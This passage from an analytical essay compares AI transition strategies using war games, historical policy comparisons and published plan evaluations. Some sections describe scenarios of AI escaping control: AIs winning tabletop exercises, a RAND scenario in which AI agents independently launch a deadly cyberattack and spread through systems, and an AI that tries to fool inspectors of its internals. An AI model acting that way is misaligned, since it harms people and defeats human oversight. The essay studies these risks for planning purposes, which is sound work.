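- Governments reacted to old problems. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were close to building the most advanced AI.
- Only a few games led to an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it.
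- Good endings almost always required cooperation, and pausing before the most advanced AI often helped.

The last two patterns matter most for Plan A. Players found agreements hard to make and keep, but the world tended to do better when they managed it. This doesn't show that the agreements caused the good endings, because teams that agreed to pause may have been more cooperative from the start and might have avoided a war anyway.

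Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They mostly describe results with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counting how the games ended.

The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans. Those playing China tended to be at least as careful about safety as those playing the US, but this may reflect the players' own attitudes more than China's.

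The designers also built some of the findings into the game. They made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that companies usually outpaced governments. The refusal to wait is better evidence, because the rules allowed waiting and the facilitators offered it. But the teams had victory conditions to meet and the game was about to end, so real companies might be more cautious.

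The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they thought likely, to shake up the players, but by 2024 that pace looked surprisingly accurate.

### Exercises by the AI Futures Project and RAND

*AI 2027* drew partly on war games, and the AI Futures Project offers to run its tabletop exercise for other groups. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of these exercises. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have better plans. A treaty that holds up in a game has therefore been tested only against plans a human could think of.

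In one of these exercises, an unusually worried and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, China sought the pause instead, while everyone else behaved roughly as the players thought they would in reality, and the AIs won easily. The US had more compute and expected to win the race, so China had little to offer it. Even countries like Brazil were afraid to back China's proposal.

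This suggests that a slowdown like Plan A may depend on the US wanting it. But there was only one game of each kind, so the players or the dice could account for the difference. The Chinese team also had only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought it could have played more boldly.

RAND has run shorter exercises on a larger scale. By October 2025 it had held 52, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, one of the researchers. Each exercise takes two hours, and the players usually act as senior advisers to the US president.

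*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups that played through the same crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

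The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If the AI had acted alone, they needed China's help to contain it. Doing both would be very hard, so players in every group wanted the government to get better at tracing attacks. Better tracing would be useful under nearly any AI plan.

The second turn arrives whatever the players recommend in the first, so by Rubel's standard the exercise is closer to a seminar than a war game. It tests what people would advise without testing the results of that advice. The RAND team also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and it won't judge which policies are best until it has run each scenario many more times.

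In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and a US company then announces that it has already built it. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players all had the same briefing, so the exercise helped separate disagreements about the situation from disagreements about which danger was greater.

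Other groups have used games to test their own strategies. In September 2025, 19 animal welfare leaders met in Warsaw to find out whether their methods would still work during rapid AI progress. In the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns. This gave the campaigners a reason to prepare alternatives to mass campaigns, though one game can't show how likely this outcome is.

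### Can language models play instead?

War games with human players are expensive and slow. A language model can play hundreds of games overnight, but it may not play like a person.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the US and China to 214 national security experts and to simulated teams of language models. The two groups broadly agreed about what to do but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In the discussions the models simulated, team members agreed with each other far too easily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. This is a serious problem for anyone using models to test whether a plan would work under reckless leaders as well as wise ones.

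In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

Those models are now old, but newer ones don't seem peaceful either. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three more recent models played 21 nuclear crises against each other, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them. No humans played the same crises, so we can't tell how much of this came from the models rather than the scenarios.

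If models playing a war game escalate too readily, treaties will look more fragile than they are. An organiser could check for this by having people and models play the same small set of games. If the plans ranked differently when people played than when models did, it would be a mistake to rely on the models for the remaining games. Models could still search for unusual moves, such as a new way of hiding chips, and people could then replay the most worrying ones.

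### What a fair comparison would need

To compare Plan A, Plan S and the default race, the organisers would start every game with the same amount of compute and the same American lead. They would decide in secret whether alignment was hard or easy in each game, and test every plan equally often under both conditions. They would also assign players to teams at random, so that no plan got all the experienced diplomats.

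Only the plan should change between games. If inspectors have a 50% chance each year of finding a hidden data centre under Plan A, inspectors with the same access should have the same chance under Plan S. Before the first game, the organisers would write down what they will measure, such as whether an AI takes over, whether a war starts and how long cheating goes unnoticed. Otherwise they could later pick whichever measure favoured their own plan.

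These games would begin after governments had adopted the plan, so they wouldn't show how likely adoption was. Studying adoption would require a separate game that started earlier.

The organisers would also need many runs. Suppose two plans both lead to catastrophe in 40% of games. If each is played five times, there is about a one-in-three chance that the number of catastrophes will differ by at least two, which would make one plan look much safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 15% and a 30% risk at the usual standard of statistical significance, the organisers would need about 120 games of each plan. At the average length of an Intelligence Rising game, playing both sets would take more than 1,000 hours. An essay from CIMSEC, a US centre for maritime security, likewise argues that repeating naval games under the same rules could show how different factors are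 related, but that large games are hard to organise even once.

Even thousands of games couldn't correct a bad rule. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a secret site each year, the site has a 12.5% chance of staying hidden for three years. If they have a 90% chance, that falls to 0.1%. Plan A could look risky or nearly foolproof depending on a number that somebody guessed. The best response is to repeat the games with different numbers, as CSIS did, to see where the ranking changes.

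Few AI games come close to meeting these conditions. Most let the players choose their own course, so they don't test a particular plan, and each game follows only one path. Adding up results from games with different designs is also risky. Rubel describes two naval games in which the same type of ship keeps sinking. In one, the umpires are testing the ship's defences, while in the other they sink ships on purpose to see how commanders handle the reports. Thefts of AI models in different games could likewise have different causes.

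A single game can still reveal a problem that planners have missed. If the team playing China finds a way around the inspections, the planners should look into it even if it happened only once. Rubel recommends combining such discoveries from many games without weighting them by how often each occurred.

Planners can then test every plan against the same problem. Intelligence Rising suggests asking what happens if somebody steals the leading model. Under Plan A, companies publish much of their research, so spies have less to gain. In a race, spies have a strong reason to steal, and a theft could wipe out the lead that Plan C needs for its safety work. Under Plan S, a thief could get only existing models, but could use them to continue banned research in secret.

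## What has comparing whole strategies found in other fields?

Nobody has carried out an AI transition plan yet, so nobody can check whether comparing such plans leads to better choices. But governments and companies have compared whole strategies for other problems, and doctors have compared treatments and measured the results. The best-known cases are encouraging, though they show less than people often claim.

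### Three policies towards the Soviet Union

In May 1953, US president Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, met in the White House solarium and decided to have three teams each work out a different policy towards the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had taken office in January after a campaign that promised to free Eastern Europe from Soviet control, but he doubted that the US could fully do this. He also worried about the cost of the Cold War, since defence had taken 68% of federal spending in 1952. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) compares the teams to lawyers arguing their cases before a judge.

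- The containment team would keep the US and its allies strong and wait for Soviet power to decline. Its leader was George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated this policy under the previous president.
- The line team would draw a line around the Soviet bloc and announce that any military advance across it meant general war.
- The rollback team would try to break up the bloc with political, economic and covert pressure, accepting a greater risk of war.

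(Officials called them Task Forces A, B and C, but the letters have nothing to do with the AI plans.)

A separate panel of experts wrote each team's instructions. The teams had seven members each, including soldiers and diplomats, and all started from the same documents and briefings. They worked for six weeks at the National War College under a cover story. The schedule Eisenhower circulated in *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) called for the teams to present drafts to the panel twice for criticism. Smith and colleagues say the teams worked independently until the first run-through, but the schedule included frequent joint sessions, so they probably knew a fair amount about each other's work.

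On 16 July they presented their policies to Eisenhower and the National Security Council, his main forum for defence and foreign policy. Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, summarised the three reports. The teams made these estimates for their own policies:

| | Containment | Line | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose side is time on? | The West's, if it stays strong | The West's, if it can keep the peace | The Soviet Union's, unless the US acts soon |
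| Risk of general war | No higher than before | Lower, because the threat is clear | Higher |
| Cost per year | About $40 billion or somewhat more in the long run | No lower than before, but steadier | About $60 billion at first, below $45 billion by 1958 |

The most important disagreement is in the first row. Kennan's team thought the Soviet Union might gradually change. The rollback team thought it wouldn't collapse unless someone destabilized it, and that within five years it would be able to deal the US a destructive blow.

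Eisenhower told the teams that their similarities mattered more than their differences, and asked them to combine the best features of the three policies. They said they couldn't. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), they disagreed about what the Soviets wanted, and could have compromised only on "a watered-down position". Eisenhower "seemed very put out", and the Council's staff had to merge the policies instead.

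### What survived of the three policies

On 30 October Eisenhower approved the result, a secret statement of policy called NSC 162/2. The text that the National Security Council (1953) adopted has something from each team:

| Team | What is in NSC 162/2 | What the Council dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Strong alliances, readiness to negotiate, and the hope that Soviet leaders' outlook would change over time | The view that the US could easily afford the cost and had no urgent need to cut taxes |
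| Line | Warnings, in specific situations, that the US would meet aggression with force | A single public line around the whole bloc, with general war as the penalty for crossing it |
| Rollback | Covert action and propaganda to cause trouble inside the bloc | The aim of breaking up the bloc and overthrowing the Chinese government |

The Council dropped the most ambitious part of rollback because it didn't think the US could detach a major Eastern European country from the Soviet bloc unless the Soviets agreed or there was a war. It was also wary of relying on the threat to start a general war over a local attack, because that threat would become less useful as general war became more devastating.

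The teams may not have been the source of the ideas in the table, since many were already in circulation. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) reviews how historians and participants have assessed the exercise. Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, said that Solarium hadn't directly produced any policy. The Council's planning board took over afterwards, the military chiefs held their own review, and the Treasury argued with them about money. Historians disagree about which team mattered most. Some say Kennan's, some say the line team, and others think Eisenhower combined all three.

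The historian Richard Immerman argues that Eisenhower "stacked the deck". Eisenhower put Kennan in charge of the containment team and placed Andrew Goodpaster, an officer he trusted, on the rollback team to moderate it. A fourth option, preventive war, disappeared early on. If Immerman is right, Eisenhower already knew roughly what he wanted and used the exercise mainly to bring his officials round to it.

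That could still be valuable, because the people who would carry out the policy had heard the best case for rollback, including what it would cost, before the president rejected it. Goodpaster said that Eisenhower then no longer needed to influence every decision. Supporters of an AI plan might likewise accept a different plan more readily if they had been able to argue properly for their own.

It is much harder to say whether the policy itself was better. Smith and colleagues write that Solarium arguably helped to prevent nuclear war, but nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without it. A critic whom Hudson discusses says that costs didn't go as Eisenhower had hoped. The US nuclear arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1961, according to the National Park Service.

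The merging is the weakest part of Solarium as a model. Three teams spent six weeks developing one policy each, and the government then adopted a mixture that no team had developed or defended. The parts of a good plan may not work without each other, so anyone who combines two AI plans should treat the result as a new plan and criticize it as thoroughly as the originals.

### Where to keep the bombers

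In the early 1950s the US Air Force planned to fly many of its bombers to overseas bases if war came, because most couldn't reach the Soviet Union from home without refuelling. RAND began studying the question in the summer of 1951. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, also known as R-266, compared four systems:

1. Bombers operate from advanced bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union.
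2. Bombers operate from overseas bases further back.
3. Bombers operate from the US and refuel in the air.
4. Bombers operate from the US and land at overseas bases only to refuel.

RAND's abstract of Wohlstetter and colleagues lists four distances that mattered: from the bases to the targets, to the best entry points into Soviet defences, to the sources of the bases' supplies, and to the places from which the Soviets could attack. A base near the targets saves fuel and time but is easier to bomb.

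Anyone who ignored that danger would have favoured the overseas bases. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) considered a case in which bombers based overseas could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in the same time as they could from the US. The air force could therefore do the same job with less than 40% as many aircraft.

That advantage depends on the bombers surviving until they take off. Let o be the share of bombers that survive an attack on the overseas bases, and h the share that survive at home. If a surviving bomber overseas can fly 2.5 times as many strikes, the two forces are equal when

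2.5 × o = h, or o = 0.4h.

If 90% of the bombers at home would survive, the overseas force is worse once fewer than 36% of its own would.

Wohlstetter's team concluded that a surprise attack could destroy most bombers on the ground overseas. Counting those losses reversed the ranking, and the fourth system came out best. It exposed bombers to attack overseas only while they refuelled, and it cost much less than refuelling them all in the air.

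RAND briefed the air force extensively, and the air force largely adopted the recommendation. This is a clearer case than Solarium because the analysts' argument was specific and the policy changed in the direction they proposed. But the Soviets never attacked the bases, so the survival figures remained estimates.

The ranking also went out of date quickly. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defences they had recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against ballistic missiles, which the Soviets might have by the end of the decade and which would arrive with almost no warning. A ranking of AI plans could become outdated in a similar way if, for example, a new training method made small clusters of chips as dangerous as large ones.

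A good comparison can also leave things out. Wohlstetter wrote about overseas bases again a few years later and had to defend that article against a critic. He replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that the article had covered only one function of the bases, their support for nuclear deterrence. They also had other military, political and economic uses, and he considered them indispensable.

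### Several versions of every drug project

Drug companies have to choose which possible medicines to develop, and they get most of their information from the people seeking money for them. At SmithKline Beecham, each project's supporters competed for funds. *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) describes how, in 1993, the company began trying to take the politics out of these decisions.

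In most companies, a project's supporters develop one plan and present it as the only sensible one, so managers can only accept or reject it. SmithKline Beecham asked each team for four versions of its project: the existing plan, one with more money, one with less, and one that stopped the project but saved as much of its value as possible.

Analysts then valued each version with decision trees, which set out the possible results and their probabilities. R&D Today reports that they gave an upper and a lower value, and that a panel debated these until everyone was content. An independent group inside the company chose a portfolio, the set of projects to fund, only after that debate. The panel could discuss the whole set without arguing again about each drug's value.

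Comparing whole strategies made cuts easier to defend. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment* describes a hypothetical project leader who complains that a cut will lose the company $10 million in value. The managers can agree, then show that the money saved will produce $15 million elsewhere.

SmithKline Beecham expected the new portfolio to triple its return, according to R&D Today. The consultancy EVERSANA, one of whose executives worked on the project, reports that the company publicly claimed a gain of $2.6 billion. Both figures are forecasts of what the drugs would earn, and they were produced by the same process they are meant to show was successful. No similar company kept its old process for comparison.

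Choosing the option with the highest estimate also exaggerates the gain. Suppose four versions of a project are each really worth $100 million, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of the four estimates will average about $121 million, because it usually belongs to a version the analysts overestimated. The company would seem to gain $21 million by choosing among four equally good versions.

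The same thing would happen with AI plans. If four plans all had a 30% risk of catastrophe and the estimates had similar errors of 5 percentage points, the safest-looking plan would appear to have a risk of about 25%. People should expect the winner to be more dangerous than it looks, especially if they have compared many versions, but this isn't a reason to choose a different plan.

### When people consider only one option

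Paul Nutt, a management researcher, spent decades collecting decisions made by organisations. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) reports on 356 of them, from medium-sized and large organisations in the US and Canada. Half had failed, and Nutt blamed managers who imposed solutions, limited the search for alternatives and used their power to push plans through.

Only 29% of the managers' decisions in Nutt's research involved more than one option, and the managers looked for options beyond those available at the start in only 15%. These figures come from *The problem of decision choice* (2019), an investor's blog post that took them from a popular book.

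Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, who are mathematicians and computer scientists, tried to explain Nutt's results. They report that slightly more than half of the decisions with one option failed. People usually quote failure rates of 52% for decisions with one option and 32% for those with two or more.

A simple calculation gives some reason for caution about this apparently strong evidence for comparing options. Suppose that any option has a 52% chance of failing, and that a manager with two options gets two independent chances. Both options would fail 27% of the time, and exactly one would fail another 50% of the time. To reduce failures to 32%, the manager would have to pick the better option in about 90% of the cases where only one would fail. Some managers may be that good, but it seems a lot to expect of people who otherwise choose badly so often.

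Different managers might account for the gap instead. Suppose careful managers fail 24% of the time and careless ones 56%, however many options they consider. If careful managers make one in eight of the decisions with a single option and three in four of the rest, then

- with one option, failures are 0.125 × 24% + 0.875 × 56% = 52%
- with more options, failures are 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 56% = 32%.

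The second option would make no difference in this example. Something like this is plausible, since Nutt also found that successful managers set clear objectives and involved the right people. Managers in a crisis may also have less time to look for alternatives and a higher chance of failing anyway.

The failures researchers can see may not be typical either. In *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt warned that people tend to cover up failures that nobody has noticed, so the true failure rate may be higher than half. If managers hide some kinds of failure more than others, the comparison between one option and several could be wrong in either direction.

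*How to make better decisions*, a blog post, gives another popular figure that is more dramatic. Leaders of a medium-sized technology firm looked back at their decisions from ten years earlier. The share they rated as very good was six times as large when they had considered two options as when they had considered only one. But this was a single firm, and its leaders were judging their own decisions from memory.

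Before starting a major weapons programme, the US Defense Department is supposed to carry out an analysis of alternatives, which compares the effectiveness, cost and risk of several ways of meeting a military need. Husband and Kaspersen explain in *The AoA* that department policy had long required this before Congress put the requirement into law in 2009.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how well this worked. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that many of the analyses considered too few options or gave too little attention to their risks. Programmes with a limited analysis tended to have worse cost and schedule problems than those with a thorough one. This was partly because the programmes' sponsors had settled on a solution too early, so the analysis could only justify their choice.

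beSpacific's *GAO Report on Weaknesses in the Defense Acquisitions Process* quotes a summary saying that every programme without a credible analysis ran late, over budget or both. Large weapons programmes often do that anyway, so GAO's comparison between limited and thorough analyses is more useful. Even so, programmes with difficult technology may be both harder to analyse and more likely to run late.

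A missile defence programme shows the risk of comparing too few options. In 2013 GAO criticised the Missile Defense Agency for considering only a narrow range of missiles when planning a new interceptor to protect the US. The agency had also assumed it would base the interceptors in Romania and Poland. Its later analysis showed that Romania was a poor location because of the flight paths, and that the programme would need more development and money. The Pentagon gave up on the interceptor in March 2013.

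In GAO's *Best Practices for the Analysis of Alternatives Process*, one team identifies and assesses the options and somebody else chooses between them, using criteria set in advance. This separation doesn't help much if the sponsor controls which options reach the team. If a government asked for a comparison of ways to win an AI race with China, for example, the analysts could do excellent work and still leave out every plan that avoids the race.

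### Comparing treatments directly

Medicine provides much better evidence, because doctors can give different treatments to thousands of similar people and count what happens. By the 1990s they knew that drugs for high blood pressure prevented illness and death, but not which drug to try first. Researchers had tested many of the drugs against a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. These trials showed that a drug was better than nothing, but not whether it was better than the other drugs.

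Comparing the results of separate placebo trials can be misleading. Suppose one drug cuts the stroke rate from 10% to 7% in its trial, and another cuts it from 6% to 4% in a different trial. The first drug prevents more strokes per hundred patients, but the second prevents a larger share of strokes. The patients in the first trial were at higher risk, so we can't tell from either figure which drug would do better in the same people.

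The trial known as ALLHAT gave patients different active drugs instead. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial* (2014), the patients were at least 55 and had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. Researchers assigned them at random to one of four drugs:

| Drug | Patients | Result |
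| --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorthalidone, a cheap diuretic | 15,255 | The standard for comparison |
| Amlodipine | 9,048 | Similar for heart attacks, more heart failure |
| Lisinopril | 9,054 | Similar for heart attacks, more strokes and heart failure |
| Doxazosin | 9,067 | The researchers stopped this part early because of excess heart failure |

The main outcome was a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. Wiki Journal Club's *ALLHAT* notes that the three drugs remaining in the trial performed about equally well on it. The differences were in other outcomes. In the ALLHAT Officers and Coordinators (2002), in *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients*, the figures for lisinopril and chlorthalidone after six years were:

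| Outcome | Lisinopril | Chlorthalidone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any major cardiovascular disease | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| Heart failure | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| Stroke | 6.3% | 5.6% |

For every 1,000 patients, those who started on lisinopril had about ten more cases of heart failure and seven more strokes than those who started on chlorthalidone. The researchers concluded that doctors should normally start with a diuretic like chlorthalidone, which was at least as good as the other drugs and cheaper.

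Doxazosin is the most instructive of the four. Doctors prescribe it to lower blood pressure, and it does, but *Diuretics are still the preferred initial drugs for high blood pressure* (2003) reports that the researchers stopped testing it because too many patients developed congestive heart failure. A treatment can do well on an outcome that is easy to measure and badly on the one people care about. Similarly, an AI plan could slow training runs without making an AI takeover less likely.

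The trial's clearest differences were in secondary outcomes, and researchers who check several of these will sometimes find a difference by chance. Patients on lisinopril also had slightly higher blood pressure during the trial, which could explain some of their extra strokes. Even so, doctors learned things about the drugs from this trial that they couldn't have learned from more placebo trials.

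AI transition plans are in roughly the position of those drugs before ALLHAT. People who propose a plan usually argue that it is better than the default race. Several of them could be right, but that doesn't tell a government which plan to choose. Researchers can't run a randomised trial of whole plans, but they can test some of the parts directly. For example, they could hide chips in a set of data centres and have several inspection teams look for them with different methods.

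### What the successes have in common

A weak alternative that nobody believes in makes the favourite look good without testing it. In each successful case, somebody developed the alternatives seriously. The rollback team included people who could plan covert operations, and SmithKline Beecham made the project teams themselves work out how to manage with less money.

Each comparison also used the same evidence and measures for every option. The Solarium teams had the same briefings, RAND counted losses on the ground for every basing system, and the ALLHAT researchers counted heart attacks the same way for every drug. The person who made the final choice also wasn't one of the competing advocates. The weak defence analyses often lacked this separation, because a sponsor had effectively chosen an option before the comparison began.

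Many of the gains came from finding a better option instead of ranking the original ones. RAND's fourth system kept the advantages of overseas refuelling without keeping the bombers overseas, and several of SmithKline Beecham's new versions were worth more than the existing plans. The adaptive plans for the Colorado River came from studying how simpler ones failed. The most useful result of comparing Plan A with Plan S might be a plan that neither side had proposed.

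However, famous successes are a selected sample. If nine out of ten strategic comparisons give every team the same briefing, about nine out of ten famous successes will have done so too, even if using the same briefing makes no difference. To find out whether it helps, researchers would need to know how often it was done in comparisons that went badly, and people write about those less often.

Solarium's reputation shows how the selection can happen. Its documents stayed secret until the mid-1980s, and two team members hardly discussed it in interviews in the early 1970s. Hudson explains that historians then opened Eisenhower's archives and began to think more highly of him. Goodpaster also praised the exercise highly in later interviews. The Cold War soon ended peacefully, which made the strategy look wise, but historians might have cited Solarium as an example of groupthink if it had ended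 in a nuclear war.

Others have copied Eisenhower's Project Solarium, though as far as Hudson knows no later president has. In 2018 Congress set up a Cyberspace Solarium Commission, in which three teams worked on three strategies for cybersecurity. Like the original, it ended up with a mixture of all three, and it made more than 75 recommendations.

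## What have comparisons of AI transition plans concluded so far?

In the published comparisons of AI transition plans, researchers describe several options, judge each against a list of risks and say which they prefer. They rely mostly on their own judgment, and hardly any of their numbers come from data. Since 2025, most have preferred an international slowdown or halt to a race, but they disagree about whether a slowdown or a halt is better.

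### Hubinger's 11 proposals

An early comparison was about how to build safe AI, not what governments should do. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: if the AI really pursued the goal its developers trained it on, would we like the result?
- Inner alignment: would the training produce an AI that pursues that goal?
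- Training competitiveness: could a leading team afford to train AI this way without losing its lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished AI do the work people want advanced AI for?

In one proposal, developers train an AI in a simulated world that rewards cooperation and honesty, then inspect its internal workings for signs of deception. Hubinger thought the inspectors could plausibly catch an AI that had learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that was trying to fool them. Training could also be expensive, because complicated worlds are hard to simulate.

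Hubinger didn't rank the proposals. He considered all four properties necessary, so being cheap couldn't make up for being unsafe, and many of his verdicts depended on unknowns, such as how good the inspection tools would become. He did rule out doing nothing, because although a team that builds nothing can't directly cause a catastrophe, it also doesn't make the world any safer.

He covered only ways of building advanced AI, so he left out global agreements not to build it. Later comparisons are mostly about whether to have such an agreement and what it should allow.

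### Three strategies on one map

In 2024 Martin and colleagues compared three strategies for governments. (A year later Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, named this as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own.)

- Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI at home and through international agreements. Trustworthy developers build defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, before dangerous AI spreads.
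- Under strategic advantage, the US or a small alliance takes control of its AI companies, wins the race and uses aligned AI to contain everyone else's.
- Under a global moratorium, countries slow or stop the training of AI above some level of capability until they know how to go further safely.

The main criterion was avoiding extinction and other terrible futures. The second was avoiding a permanent bad government, and the third was leaving people free to keep improving their values and institutions.

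They judged the strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to do any remote worker's job. They showed the results as a heat map, a grid whose colours indicate which strategy does best in each case. Roughly, it looks like this:

| | AI arrives within 5 years | In 5 to 20 years | In more than 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
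| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is very hard, winning the AI race doesn't help, because the winner can't control what it has built. If alignment is easy but AI arrives soon, the bigger dangers are misuse and conflict, and a single project that is far ahead might be able to contain them. If AI is more than 20 years away, ordinary regulation and research have time to work, even if alignment is hard.

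The top left cell of the table is less settled than it looks. The team also thought that if AI arrived as early as 2027, a moratorium might be necessary even with easy alignment, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. They wrote this three years before 2027, which begins next month.

The heat map assumes that the reader starts out indifferent between the three strategies, so it shows how the two variables should change someone's ranking, but not what the ranking should be. If strategic advantage beats cooperative development by 10 points in one square, someone who had already marked strategic advantage down by 25 points because they expect it to start a war should still prefer cooperative development by 15.

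The map also assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle. The team thought governments were most likely to adopt cooperative development and least likely to adopt a moratorium, but they left those odds out of the map. The moratorium therefore comes out best in two of the three squares in the bottom row despite its low odds. The map is a fair way to judge which strategy would be best if adopted, but deciding which one to campaign for also depends on the odds it leaves out.

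Assuming feasibility also hides a danger specific to moratoriums, which is partial success. If the careful countries stop and a reckless one continues, the reckless one could build the first dangerous AI while nobody else has the means to defend against it. A partial moratorium would probably win far fewer squares than a complete one.

The analysis may be most useful for comparing how easily governments could change course. Governments that begin with cooperation can later tighten the rules into a moratorium or, if cooperation fails, try to win a race. An arms race is much harder to call off. A moratorium could give way to cooperation, but progress might then be very fast if companies had kept making chips during the moratorium. Someone who doesn't know which square of the map they are in therefore has a reason to start with the strategy that is easiest to leave, which is partly why the team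 treated cooperative development as the default.

The team chose the three strategies after reviewing the literature and talking to experts, but the colours reflect only its members' beliefs. The team didn't attach probabilities to the colours, so readers can't tell which boundaries are close calls.

### Barnett and Scher's off switch

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In May 2025 they compared four scenarios:

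- Off switch and halt: countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, and later use them for a global halt that could last decades.
- US national project: the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
- Light touch: companies carry on much as they do today, with little government interference.
- Threat of sabotage: the US and China keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far.

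They rated each scenario on four risks. "Lock-in" means that something harmful becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

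On these ratings, the halt dominates every other plan, since none is safer on any of the four risks. Choosing it therefore doesn't require deciding whether a war is worse than a dictatorship. The plan to threaten sabotage also dominates the national project.

A small change in some of the ratings would undo this result. If the halt's risk of lock-in were high instead of mid, it would rate worse on lock-in than both light touch and the threat of sabotage, so the choice would depend on how much someone feared dictatorship. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an off switch, though they think careful design and shared enforcement would reduce the danger. The halt would still be dominant if its risk of war were mid instead of low, perhaps because countries might have to use force to enforce it.

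The bigger problem is that the ratings don't seem to measure the same thing for each scenario. The comparison lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but rates three of the four risks as low, which seems right only for a halt that governments manage to carry out. In contrast, its ratings for the national project count everything that could go wrong on the way. The US would have to stay ahead, keep its AI out of terrorists' hands, avoid a war, align its superintelligence, turn its technical lead into control over other countries and then not become a tyranny. A rating for an attempted halt would have to include the chance that it collapses.

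They also call the halt "not a complete strategy", because they leave open how AI development would eventually resume. They mention a single international project as one possibility. So they are comparing a plan that goes only as far as a long halt with a national project that goes all the way to superintelligence.

Their case against the other scenarios doesn't depend on the ratings. They can't see how the light-touch scenario would last, since governments will want more control over AI once it matters to their armed forces. The threat of sabotage works only if security at AI projects is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough that a rival government can see what is going on and interfere. That might be true while training takes many thousands of chips in huge buildings, but it might stop being true later.

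The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, because building it doesn't commit anyone to using it, and even people who expect alignment to be easy might want a way to shut down a model that terrorists had stolen. Barnett and Scher say there isn't enough political will for a halt now, so they mainly ask to preserve the option of halting.

They were unusually open about what would change their minds. Besides the feasibility of a halt, they list whether defences can keep up with weapons such as engineered viruses, since cooperative development relies on defence. They also list the view that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. If the first superintelligence will be misaligned, it makes little difference whether Americans or Chinese build it, but someone who thinks the winner could control it will care much more about who wins.

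Earlier descriptions of these scenarios were vague, so Barnett and Scher had to fill in some details, and they warn that they may have misrepresented other people's positions. Nobody who favoured a national project helped to write the version that Barnett and Scher rejected.

### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, takes a different approach, in which each plan suits a different amount of political will. (His letters don't match the ones in *AI 2040*.)

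| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Whatever compute the team can get |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

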